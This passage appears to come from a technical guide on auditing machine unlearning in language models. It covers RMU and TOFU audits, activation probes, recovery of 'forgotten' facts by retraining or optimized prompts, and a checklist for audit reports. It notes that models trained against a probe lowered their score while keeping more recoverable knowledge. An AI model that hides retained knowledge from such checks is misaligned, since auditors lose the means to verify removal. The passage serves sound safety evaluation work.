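| Level | Level | Neither test found remaining knowledge. The facts may be gone, or hidden from both tests. |

The original version of the invented case belongs in the first row, and the 33% version belongs in the third. If the audit had used only the linear probe, the original version would have been in the second row, like the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Deeb and Roger retrained.

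RMU can also end up in the first or last row, depending on its settings. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited 398 public models that other researchers had made to forget TOFU authors. The team used a linear approximation of the later layers to translate activations into words, then counted how often a forgotten name appeared among the top ten words even though the model didn't say it. Their scale runs from 0, the level of a model trained without those authors, to 1, the level of the original model. They then retrained several of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on different ones, giving the reference model the same retraining.

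One group of RMU models scored 0.59 on the activation measure and 0.695 on a measure of how many held-out answers returned after retraining. Another group scored 0.05 and 0.000 on the same measures. We therefore can't tell much about what a particular model retains just from knowing that it is an RMU model.

Across all the retrained models, the rank correlation between the activation score and the recovery of held-out answers was only 0.35, so a result in one of the mixed rows should not surprise an auditor. The score was also almost useless for predicting which individual answers would return, so an auditor can use it to compare models but not to certify that a particular fact is gone.

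### What a report must state

- The target variable: what the test tries to recover, and in what form. Feng and colleagues used an optimized prompt to raise a model's biology accuracy to 53.9% when they scored the letter it preferred, but only to 26.3% when they scored its written answers.
- The probe family: its type, size and limits on coefficients, the layers and tokens it used, and whether the developer trained the model against a similar probe. When Song and colleagues trained models to lower their own activation score, it fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but recovery after retraining rose from 0.283 to 0.387.
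- The controls: the scores of the original and reference models under the same probe and the same retraining, results for shuffled labels, and how the auditor split the facts.
- The training budget: the data, the number of steps, the optimizer, every learning rate tried, and which weights the auditor trained. Rosati and colleagues add the scaling of the released weights, since this can change the speed of recovery. Feng and colleagues would also have auditors disclose how much information the attack itself supplies. By their estimate, a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, enough to encode the roughly 1,430 bits of correct answers that one such prompt had produced.
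- The seeds: how many runs the auditor made and how far they differed, along with the number of questions and the standard errors. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared two defenses against harmful fine-tuning under the same attack, with lower scores being better. RepNoise scored 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2 with three seeds, while BECON scored between 32.9 and 34.3. Someone who ran only the first seed would have picked RepNoise, which did worse with the other two.
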